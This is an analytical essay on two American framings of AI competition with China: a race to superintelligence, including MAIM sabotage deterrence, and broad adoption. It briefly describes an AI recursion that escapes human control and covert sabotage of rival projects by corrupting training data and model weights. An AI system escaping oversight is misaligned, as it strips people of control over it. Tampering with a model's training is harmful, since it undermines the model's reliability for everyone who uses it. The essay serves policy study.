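# Superintelligence race or broad adoption: how prominent AI strategy authors moved between two arguments

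## The two framings and the people who use them

American writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security tend to make one of two arguments about competition with China. Some argue that AI far more capable than people may arrive soon, and that the country controlling it could dominate all the others. Others argue that the winner will be the country that uses AI most widely, in its own factories and hospitals and in its exports. A few authors have made both arguments, sometimes within months of each other. The clearest example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who has spent much of the past decade advising the US government on technology.

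In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper called AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain "the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb" and proposed ways for states to deter one another from grabbing it (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). On 19 August 2025 the New York Times ran an op-ed by Schmidt and Selina Xu headlined "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I." Xu researches China and AI in Schmidt's family office, according to Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026). In the op-ed, excerpted in the blog post *NYTimes on AI* (2025), she and Schmidt worried that American companies were chasing a distant goal and neglecting the AI they already had.

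### What the words mean

The March paper and the August op-ed discuss slightly different things. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote about superintelligence, which they defined as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Schmidt and Xu wrote mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. That is a lower standard, though definitions of AGI vary. Schmidt (2025), in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, a December essay for TIME, described AGI as systems that "could equal or surpass human cognition". Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, used a stricter definition in their reply to the op-ed. They defined AGI as AI that exceeds human cognitive skills in all domains, which is close to what the March paper calls superintelligence.

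The shifting meaning of AGI matters when checking whether an author has been consistent. Someone can believe without contradiction that AGI in the weaker sense is near and that superintelligence is far away. But on CSET's definition, doubting AGI more or less means doubting superintelligence too.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets through training. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given date, and they cost so much to train that few companies try. Most American developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Many writers, including Schmidt, use "open-source" to mean roughly the same thing, although strictly that term should also cover the training code and data. The Chinese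 company DeepSeek made open-weight models famous in Washington when it released R1 in January 2025. Much of the argument over open models starts from the fact that a developer cannot take back weights after publishing them.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do further research. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Hendrycks and his co-authors noted that a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into one year. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) dismissed recursive self-improvement as a "rhetorical crutch" and wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible.

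Diffusion is easier to define than superintelligence. In *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, Culbreth (2026) follows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in defining it as the widespread adoption of a new technology.

### The framings and the policies they favour

Writers often compare AI to electricity. Hendrycks and his co-authors rejected that comparison because it leaves out the danger to national security, and compared AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons instead. Much of the disagreement between the two framings stems from which comparison a writer starts with. It matters enormously who gets a bomb first and who else can get one. Being first matters much less with a general-purpose technology like electricity, because its economic effect comes from use across many sectors.

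In the superintelligence-race framing, the main strategic question is who first builds, controls or blocks superintelligence. Such a system could speed up all later military research, so its sole owner might gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", an advantage so large that it upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will. If that is right, a short lead could be worth more than decades of steady economic growth, and a thief who copied the weights could erase it overnight. Writers who hold this view tend to favour tight security at the laboratories, controls on where advanced chips go, and deterrence. In the March paper, deterrence means threatening sabotage against any state that seeks sole control.

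These writers worry about a race to superintelligence, but they disagree on whether the United States should run it. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China proposed a government programme to build superhuman AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. Schmidt and his co-authors opposed the idea. Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* that they feared such a push would provoke hostile countermeasures. They still belong in this framing because their whole objection depends on superintelligence being important enough that rivals would sabotage an effort to build it.

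In the diffusion framing, the main strategic question is who puts AI to use most widely and fastest, at home and in export markets. A model adds little to a country's output until firms and public agencies change how they work, so a country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead. Foreign adoption matters too. The Guardian's *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) quotes the claim that the "number one factor" in the contest between the United States and China is whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly. Writers who think this way tend to favour worker training, help for organisations that want to deploy AI, open models that users can adapt cheaply, and exports. Schmidt recommended most of these measures in his December essay. He asked companies to retrain workers and make powerful models accessible to small and midsize businesses, and he wanted the country to "reclaim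 open-source leadership".

Some policies suit both framings. Expanding the electricity supply is the clearest example, because data centres need power both to train frontier models and to answer users' queries. Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*, reported that Schmidt sees electricity as a "natural limit" on superintelligence. Five months later, in the essay that warned against neglecting adoption, Schmidt again called for an end to the energy bottleneck. Domestic chip factories also serve both purposes. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about an author's framing from that author's support for power stations or chip plants.

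The two framings support different policies on open models and chip exports, but governments don't always have to choose between them. The March paper warns that open-weight AI makes it easier for terrorists and other malicious actors to get dangerous capabilities, while a writer concerned with adoption sees free models as the quickest way to win users abroad. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected the view that American firms should sell chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries. Even so, a government could sell chips freely to allies while refusing China, or let developers publish modest models but not dangerous ones.

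A writer can also use both framings. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that successful AI adoption "will be a determining factor in national strength", though it gives deterrence more prominence. In December 2025 Schmidt put both arguments in the same short essay: AGI could shift the balance of power, and America could win the frontier and still lose the era. CSET's analysts agreed with the August op-ed that American firms were too narrowly focused, then pointed out that China is pursuing both AGI and broad adoption. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise want the United States to extend its lead over China and, where possible, to speed up the use of existing AI. A change of emphasis from one text to the next is therefore weak evidence that an author has changed his mind. Stronger evidence would be a reversal, in which the author contradicts an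 earlier claim or recommends the opposite policy.

### Who writes this literature

Most of these authors have held public office, run a technology company or worked at a think tank, and several have done more than one. Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. CSET's analysts answered his op-ed and Schmidt's together. Tim Fist and Saif Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Wang went from Scale AI to Meta, where he is now chief AI officer. He has kept to the theme of the March paper, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as writing that "superintelligence is arriving".

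These authors publish in forms that vary widely in length and care, and Schmidt has used nearly all of them. He chaired a commission whose report ran to 756 pages, and he wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) presented the commission's findings to two House panels. In July 2025 he appeared on the podcast Moonshots, where the conversation opened with his claim that AI is "under-hyped" (transcript in The Singju Post). A commission report is negotiated so that many people can sign it. An op-ed has room for one point and usually carries a headline that its authors did not write. A podcast guest may be thinking aloud. Two statements by the same person can therefore differ because of their form, even if the person's beliefs have not changed.

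Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman of Google and later of its parent company, Alphabet. He still held that post when he began his government work in 2016, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter brought him onto the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he chaired the board until 2020.

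Schmidt's most important public office was the chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created this temporary advisory body in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for national security. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 commissioners. The biographical note to Schmidt's *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022) dates his chairmanship from 2019 to 2021, while Air & Space Forces Magazine dates his service from 2018, the year of the founding statute. The commission could only advise, but its *Final Report* of March 2021 came with draft legislation and draft executive orders that officials could use at once.

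When the Commission wound down, Schmidt set up and led a private successor. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2021) announced its launch on 5 October of that year, with the stated aim of strengthening America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. Its model was a study project that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Kissinger led. The Project has no legal mandate, and a Schmidt family nonprofit funded it, but otherwise it looks much like the Commission. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary and the Commission's vice chair, joined the board. The Commission's executive director, Yll Bajraktari, became the Project's chief executive, and other staff moved too. Bajraktari later told a group of senators that the Project was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the Commission.

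This continuity helps explain why a few authors carry weight in Washington. They know the officials they are writing for, and many were once officials themselves. After the commissioners approved their final report, Schmidt said that "we have to now sell this to the key decision makers", according to The Debrief. Congress had already put some of the Commission's earlier recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021.

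Outsiders also read the Project's publications as a guide to thinking in Washington. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Eric Schmidt’s blueprint for US technology strategy*, compares the Project's May 2024 strategy report with "Situational Awareness", an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the following month. Aschenbrenner forecast superintelligence within the decade and urged the US government to prepare for it. The post concludes that fairly mainstream policy discussion was already moving toward his views. Critics of the industry see these authors as even closer to the state. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls the US government, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the "chief enabler" of the race to AGI.

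The evidence of influence is much better for the Commission than for anything Schmidt has written since, because readers can compare the Commission's recommendations with the text of a statute. There is no similar record for an op-ed, and an official who repeats its argument may already have held that view.

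## The argument that superintelligence is a decisive prize

Hendrycks, Schmidt and colleagues based their March 2025 paper on four claims: superintelligence may arrive soon, AI systems that do AI research will turn a small lead into a large one, a large lead will bring military and economic dominance, and rival states will foresee this and act to prevent it. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made much the same case nine months earlier in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Although they agreed on most of these claims, they gave Washington opposite advice. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and colleagues warned against any attempt to win it outright.

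### How a small lead could grow

Hendrycks and colleagues gave no date for superintelligence and wrote only that AI researchers now anticipate it. Aschenbrenner called AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He expected vastly superhuman AI about a year after that, according to a forum post, *Summary of Situational Awareness*. In surveys, researchers have given later dates, although those dates keep moving closer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

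A government can start planning before it settles this, since it also plans for wars it thinks unlikely. The March paper recommends little more than such planning. Aschenbrenner's advice depends more on timing. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his warning that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether he was right.

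The claim that a lead will grow depends on AI doing AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for research and development that AI systems carry out entirely on their own, unlike current practice, in which AI helps human researchers. In their example, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, so 10,000 copies of it would in theory equal a million researchers working around the clock. They argue that even a much smaller effect, a tenfold speedup overall, would be dangerous.

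If automation made research ten times faster, a lead of a few months could grow to several years. Suppose country A is four months ahead of country B, measured in months of research at today's pace. If both countries keep to that pace, A is still four months ahead a year later. But if A automates its research on the first day and runs ten times faster while B continues as before, A makes 120 months of progress that year and B makes 12. A's lead grows from 4 months to 112, or more than nine years.

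After four months, however, B reaches the point at which A automated, and it may then be able to automate too. By then A is 40 months of progress ahead. If B does automate, the gap stays at 40 months because both countries then progress at the same speed. B could also steal A's models and methods, which would eliminate the lead.

| Illustration: A starts four months ahead | A's lead after one year, in months of ordinary research |
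|---|---|
| Neither country automates its research | 4 |
| Only A automates, and runs ten times faster | 112 |
| B automates four months after A | 40 |
| B steals A's work after four months and then runs as fast as A | 0 |

If B automates late, A's lead is still only four calendar months, because B can then do 40 months of research in four. The lead becomes permanent only if A uses those months to stop B, or if B never manages to automate. The example also assumes a constant speedup, but in reality the speedup might fall as the easy discoveries run out, or rise as better systems do better research.

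There is little evidence yet that a lead would compound in this way. Rendall and colleagues think we are "arguably" seeing the early stages of a feedback loop, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade if AI keeps scaling without an agreed slowdown. They also cite arguments against an intelligence explosion, including one by the philosopher David Thorstad. Coding agents are weak evidence for the March paper's claim, because an agent that works under human direction is part of what that paper calls AI-assisted research. We can't infer from its usefulness how fast research would go without that direction.

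Hendrycks and colleagues also argue in the March paper that computing power is the dominant driver of AI performance, citing analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the two. If so, a million automated researchers would soon have to wait for chips to run their experiments. A slower rival with more chips might then keep up, so the leader's advantage might not be decisive.

Theft is a bigger problem for the argument. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the key algorithms or the finished model weights unless American laboratories tightened their security very soon, which he thought they could do. Hendrycks and colleagues call security good enough to stop a superpower "implausible". They write that achieving it could take years of extreme focus. They also write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other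 researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing all these people out would send talent abroad. They would settle for security that stops terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

The history of the atomic bomb supports the pessimists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of them, by Toby Ord, documents how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that ideas would leak from an AI project at a similar rate even if it were guarded as closely as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. Schmidt and his co-authors think a lead could become decisive, but also that a superpower could catch up by stealing the technology. These can both be true only under certain conditions, such as if the leader's recursive self-improvement finishes before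 the rival can use what it stole.

### What a lead could buy

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most circumstances but couldn't cancel their nuclear deterrent. The paper's examples include swarms of advanced drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a strategic monopoly could overcome the nuclear deterrent as well. AI might make this possible by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher, for instance, or by running a missile defence that leaves the other side unable to strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that sole possession of superintelligence could make a nation as overwhelming to its rivals as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

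Aschenbrenner used a more recent comparison, the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition fought Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, with technology he estimated was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

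Aschenbrenner's numbers are roughly consistent. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speedup, so a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of technology. The four-month lead in the example above would be worth a little over three years, far less than the gap he describes in Iraq. For four months to be worth 20 years, research would have to run 60 times faster. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if the intelligence explosion were rapid. A reader can accept the general argument and still doubt that such a short lead would be decisive.

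A country that invents a weapon also has to build and deploy it. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that even if superintelligence supplied the plans for a comprehensive missile defence, how fast a country could build it might depend on the industry it already had. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make a similar point about procurement and production. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat. Aschenbrenner answered the industrial problem by predicting that robots would build the factories, which makes his argument depend on one more forecast.

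If Fearon is right, a leader could expect at most subnuclear dominance, which would fall short of a strategic monopoly. Such dominance would still be an enormous advantage, and many governments would take large risks to get it or deny it to someone else.

In the less exotic, economic part of the argument, Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to turn capital into labour, so that a country's power would depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Aschenbrenner thought economic growth of tens of per cent a year was plausible. This economic argument already partly resembles the diffusion framing, because chips add nothing to an economy until somebody uses them.

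### Opposite policies from the same argument

Aschenbrenner wrote that "the United States must win", and safety was a large part of his reasoning. He wanted a lead of about two years so that American developers could stop for perhaps six months if they were losing confidence in their ability to control a system. With a lead of two months, he thought, they would keep racing anyway. He considered an early treaty hopeless because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. Once American victory looked certain, he wanted Washington to offer China a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and nonproliferation.

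Aschenbrenner took this plan from the nuclear age, when the United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. The precedent may not support him. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Aschenbrenner's offer to a defeated China looks much more like the Baruch Plan than the treaty.

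In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to establish a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is much closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. It wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", which would put the project's orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole, which doesn't necessarily mean that each endorsed this recommendation. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found broad support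 in both parties for outcompeting China.

Hendrycks and colleagues criticized the Commission's proposal as an example of the "monopoly strategy". They argued that Chinese satellites could easily spot a compound in the American desert full of chips and top researchers, and that an enemy could destroy it before it finished its work. In their view, China would not wait quietly for the United States either to dictate terms or to lose control of the AI.

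This is somewhat unfair to the Commission. Its recommendation doesn't mention a desert compound or a strategic monopoly, and the contracts it describes would go to existing companies. But the main objection still holds. A public American programme to race for AGI would alarm Beijing wherever it was located, and comparing it to the Manhattan Project would do little to reassure anyone.

### How MAIM is meant to work

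The alternative in the March paper is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that sees a rival begin a serious attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Both outcomes would be bad for the first state, so it has a reason to stop the project whether or not it believes the rival can control the AI.

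A state also has the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Spies can find out what the rival is doing, and insiders or hackers can covertly corrupt training data and model weights. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might not notice the sabotage. If covert methods failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, and then bomb the building. The most extreme step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

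The rival would struggle to protect itself. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, burying a data centre takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Enemies could also sabotage the site during construction. A government that understood this would expect to lose its money and its project, so it wouldn't try. If deterrence works as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, no attacks will take place.

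Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM describes a situation that already exists, and they recommend ways to make it safer. They want governments to agree on what each step up the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and to put large data centres far from cities. Inspections could help governments tell a dangerous project from a facility that only runs chatbots, and AI systems might one day carry out those inspections without revealing trade secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks on other countries' facilities, and compare themselves to the Cold War analysts who studied nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war.

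*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the standoff as temporary. It favors eventually building superintelligence, after a period of economic growth and better relations, through a slow intelligence recursion that several states would supervise and whose benefits they would share. The paper opposes building it in a hurry because a "full-throttle" recursion, it argues, would very probably escape human control, so a state could win the race and gain nothing from it. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. The paper warns that officials in an AI race might accept odds of disaster above one in ten.

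### Whether the threat would hold

MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than readers might expect from its name. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, and the attacker knows it. Under MAIM, a state has to notice a rival's project, recognise what it is, and decide on incomplete evidence to attack before the rival finishes it.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the proposal seriously and thought governments should have it ready, but he doubted that MAIM already describes the world. He pointed out that a real threat can still fail if nobody believes it. To be deterred, a government considering a bid for superintelligence must believe that at least one other major power takes superintelligence seriously and will try to stop it, and that the attempt will either succeed or lead to total war. If it doubts any of this, it may go ahead.

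Governments have historical reasons to doubt threats of preventive action. Mowshowitz noted that North Korea built nuclear weapons on the correct guess that nobody would escalate far enough to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the American debate in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme as an example of preventive thinking, but the United States never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments knew roughly what a nuclear bomb could do. They would have far less information if they had to decide whether a foreign training run was about to produce superintelligence.

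Mowshowitz was also unsure that sabotage would achieve much. Developers keep backups, and as AI systems take over more of the work and the error checking, a human saboteur may find fewer chances to do damage. A successful operation might delay a project by months, but he couldn't see what that would accomplish. The effect of a delay depends on how fast the projects are moving. In the example above, with research running at ten times the ordinary pace, a four-month delay would let B catch up with A. Keeping both from going further would then require another delay or an agreement.

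Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They wrote that mutual deterrence needs deliberate maintenance and that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. They proposed inspections and clear escalation ladders to reduce the risk that a government misreads its rival. But these measures work only if the governments already take superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate about it, which Mowshowitz doubted.

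The same paper says that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aiming at superintelligence are already under way. If rivals find such projects intolerable, they would presumably be sabotaging American laboratories by now. A reader's comment under the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* attributes this objection to the journalist Robert Wright. Rivals may be sabotaging the laboratories covertly, waiting because they expect to steal the results, or unconvinced that superintelligence is close. The last explanation would mean that MAIM isn't yet the default.

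A functioning MAIM regime also keeps the leading powers close together, which is a drawback. Aschenbrenner thought a tight race the most dangerous kind. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors also pose particular dangers. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified. Schmidt and his co-authors would reply that rivals can't rush to build superintelligence if each can disable the other's project. But this holds only while sabotage works. If it stopped working, two evenly matched powers would be left in the kind of race these writers fear.

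### Where adoption comes in

The March paper's strategy consists of deterrence, nonproliferation, and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. On competitiveness, the paper claims that adoption will help determine national strength. The Center for AI Safety repeated this claim in its summary for general readers, calling effective adoption "a defining factor in economic and military power".

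Hendrycks and colleagues used the history of the tank to explain how a country can make a breakthrough and still lose if it doesn't work out how to use it. Britain introduced tanks in the First World War, but Germany adopted them more systematically and overtook it in the Second. The authors wanted the armed forces to secure their supply of drones and bring AI into command systems, with explicit human approval for the most serious attacks. They also wanted chip factories outside Taiwan and easier visas for AI scientists. They suggested measuring economic strength partly by the share of GDP that comes from AI.

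The competitiveness chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* is some evidence that Schmidt cared about adoption in March 2025, but it doesn't make the case he made in August. Its advice on adoption is mostly for the military. Its economic proposals concern the supply of chips and scientists, and it contains almost nothing about how a hospital or a small manufacturer would start using AI. According to the paper, readers can skip from the end of the deterrence chapter to the conclusion, and Mowshowitz thought the competitiveness section felt "somewhat tacked on".

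Adoption still fits logically into the argument. If deterrence works, no country gets superintelligence for years, and the major powers have to compete using less capable systems. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this when they propose that superpowers compete by making chips and drones instead of trying to be the only state with capable AI. The advantage would then go to whichever country made better use of models that its rivals also had.

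## The argument that adoption decides the contest

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries overtook their rivals in past industrial revolutions by spreading a new technology through the whole economy, often without having invented it or dominated the industry that made it. He thinks officials have drawn the wrong lesson from those revolutions. If he is right, governments that worry mainly about who trains the best AI model should focus more on how widely their economies adopt AI.

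### Why a leading industry may not be enough

Ding argues against the theory of leading sectors, which historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised, according to a review from the IMF (2024). In that theory, a country that gets ahead early in a new, fast-growing industry earns outsized profits and uses them to pull away from other countries. On this view, a country should pick the industry of the future and dominate it before others can.

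Ding thinks this theory doesn't fit a general-purpose technology like electricity. In the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explained that technologies have an impact only when they spread to their potential users. Electricity took decades to spread, and most of its users were outside the electrical industry. An early lead in the industry that makes the technology is therefore weak evidence of which country will gain most from it.

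Ding argues that differences in skill explain why technology spreads faster in some countries. A breakthrough may need only a few brilliant people, but thousands of ordinary firms then need engineers who can adapt it to their own work. Ding calls the schools, training and professional standards that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". A country with superb scientists but few competent engineers could invent a technology that makes another country rich instead.

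Ding tests this argument on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead of its rivals. Ding emphasises iron machinery, which mechanised work in many trades, over cotton textiles, which usually get much of the credit. Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair machines than France did, although France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools.

In the second industrial revolution, in the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, yet the United States became the most productive economy. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms used to make goods such as guns and sewing machines. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, even though the country's best scientists lagged behind Europe's.

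The third case is the most relevant to current fears about China. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors, but the United States stayed ahead. Ding attributes this to the use of computers across more of the American economy, helped by universities that trained many software engineers.

Three cases can't prove a theory, especially when the researcher has to decide in hindsight which technology was the general-purpose one. Japan also had a financial crash and an ageing population, so its stagnation has explanations unrelated to computers. The Japanese case is good evidence that dominating a leading industry isn't enough, but weaker evidence that wide adoption decides the outcome. None of the three revolutions involved a technology that could do the research for its own next version.

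Ding's theory doesn't automatically favour China. He concluded in the book that the United States was "at present" better placed to develop the skills AI needs. He repeated the general argument in December 2025 in Good Authority's podcast episode *Who will win the AI race?*, which presents the contest as more about implementation than innovation.

### What slows AI down between the laboratory and the economy

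Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they write much less about great powers than Ding does in his book, but they explain in more detail why adoption takes time. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to transform the economy, though over decades.

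The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating several things that people treat as one under the name "AI progress". In Narayanan's slides of the same title, the sequence starts with a method, such as the large language model. Someone then builds a product with it, such as a code editor. Early users learn to do new things with the product, and eventually institutions change to suit it. Different obstacles slow each stage.

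New methods depend on research, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers are nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and may be unusually bad at finding new approaches. A better method must then be turned into a useful product, and a high score on a capability test doesn't show that anyone has done so. Users are also slow to adopt new capabilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 follow-up, reports that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after their first release. Better models had not changed that, but OpenAI's decision to have GPT-5 switch to such a model automatically did.

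Institutions are the slowest and least predictable part of adoption, because changing them often requires many people to agree. The essay gives the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the costs of not modernising are enormous and obvious. It also distinguishes highly consequential tasks from less consequential ones, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains in his summary. For example, a hospital has good reasons to adopt AI more slowly than a student using a chatbot.

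Narayanan's slides cite a 2024 estimate that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The estimate predates the wide use of coding agents, so it is out of date for programmers. It is still a useful warning about adoption statistics, because someone who uses a chatbot once a week and someone who uses it all day both count as users.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any country will get a sudden, decisive lead. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so the system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also expect rivals to keep up, writing in a May 2026 essay for their newsletter that adversaries, especially nation-states, "can match frontier capabilities within months" because the core techniques are well known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. So far, though, rivals have kept up while people, not AI systems,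 did most of the research.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5's release in August 2025 disappointed many people, a reaction they called "strange". A disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their position, since that position doesn't depend on progress stalling. Someone who turns to adoption because superintelligence now looks further away is making a different argument, and would presumably have to drop it if the next model were spectacular.

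### How large a lead would beat wider use

Suppose country A has AI with a capability of 100, and country B has AI with a capability of 80. A uses its AI in 10% of the tasks that suit it, and B in 30%. If the benefit is simply capability multiplied by the share of tasks, A gets 10 and B gets 24, so B gets more than twice the benefit from less capable AI.

B uses AI three times as widely, so A would come out ahead only if its models were more than three times as capable as B's. They start out only 1.25 times as capable. If both countries' models improve at the same rate, that ratio stays the same, and B stays ahead as long as the rates of use don't change. If A's models instead double in capability every year while B's improve by 50 percent, A's lead in capability compounds.

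| Year | A's capability | A's benefit at 10% use | B's capability | B's benefit at 30% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 80 | 24 |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 120 | 36 |
| 2 | 400 | 40 | 180 | 54 |
| 3 | 800 | 80 | 270 | 81 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 160 | 405 | 121.5 |

B is barely ahead after three years, and A passes it by the fourth without using AI in a larger share of its tasks. If better models were also easier to adopt, A would pass B much sooner. For example, if A used AI in 20% of its tasks in the first year, double its original share, it would have 40 to B's 36.

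The two framings therefore conflict mainly over whether gaps in capability stay limited and whether advanced AI removes the obstacles to its own adoption. If the gap stays small and the obstacles remain, the country that uses AI more widely wins, as Ding would predict. If the gap grows without limit, or if the best AI can spread itself everywhere, the leader in capability wins, even if institutions such as hospitals were slow to adopt AI. Someone who expects superintelligence can accept Ding's whole history of electricity but deny that AI will keep following the same pattern.

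Military uses make the second question harder. A country that wanted to disable its rival's missiles wouldn't need small manufacturers to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point when they write that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. They rely on defences to limit misuse. Their argument about slow adoption is mainly about the economy, so it does little to rebut the claim that a government could turn a large research lead into a weapon.

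The two arguments also differ in what the winner gets. A writer who says that adoption will decide who wins the AI race has usually changed the meaning of winning from gaining a strategic monopoly to becoming richer and more powerful than rivals. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked who "won" the electricity race, and pointed out that Edison's descendants don't rule the world and that every developed country now has electricity. Ding could reply that countries adopt technologies at different speeds, and that such differences once helped the United States overtake Britain. But although the United States became richer and more powerful than Britain, it couldn't give Britain orders, as it could have with a strategic monopoly.

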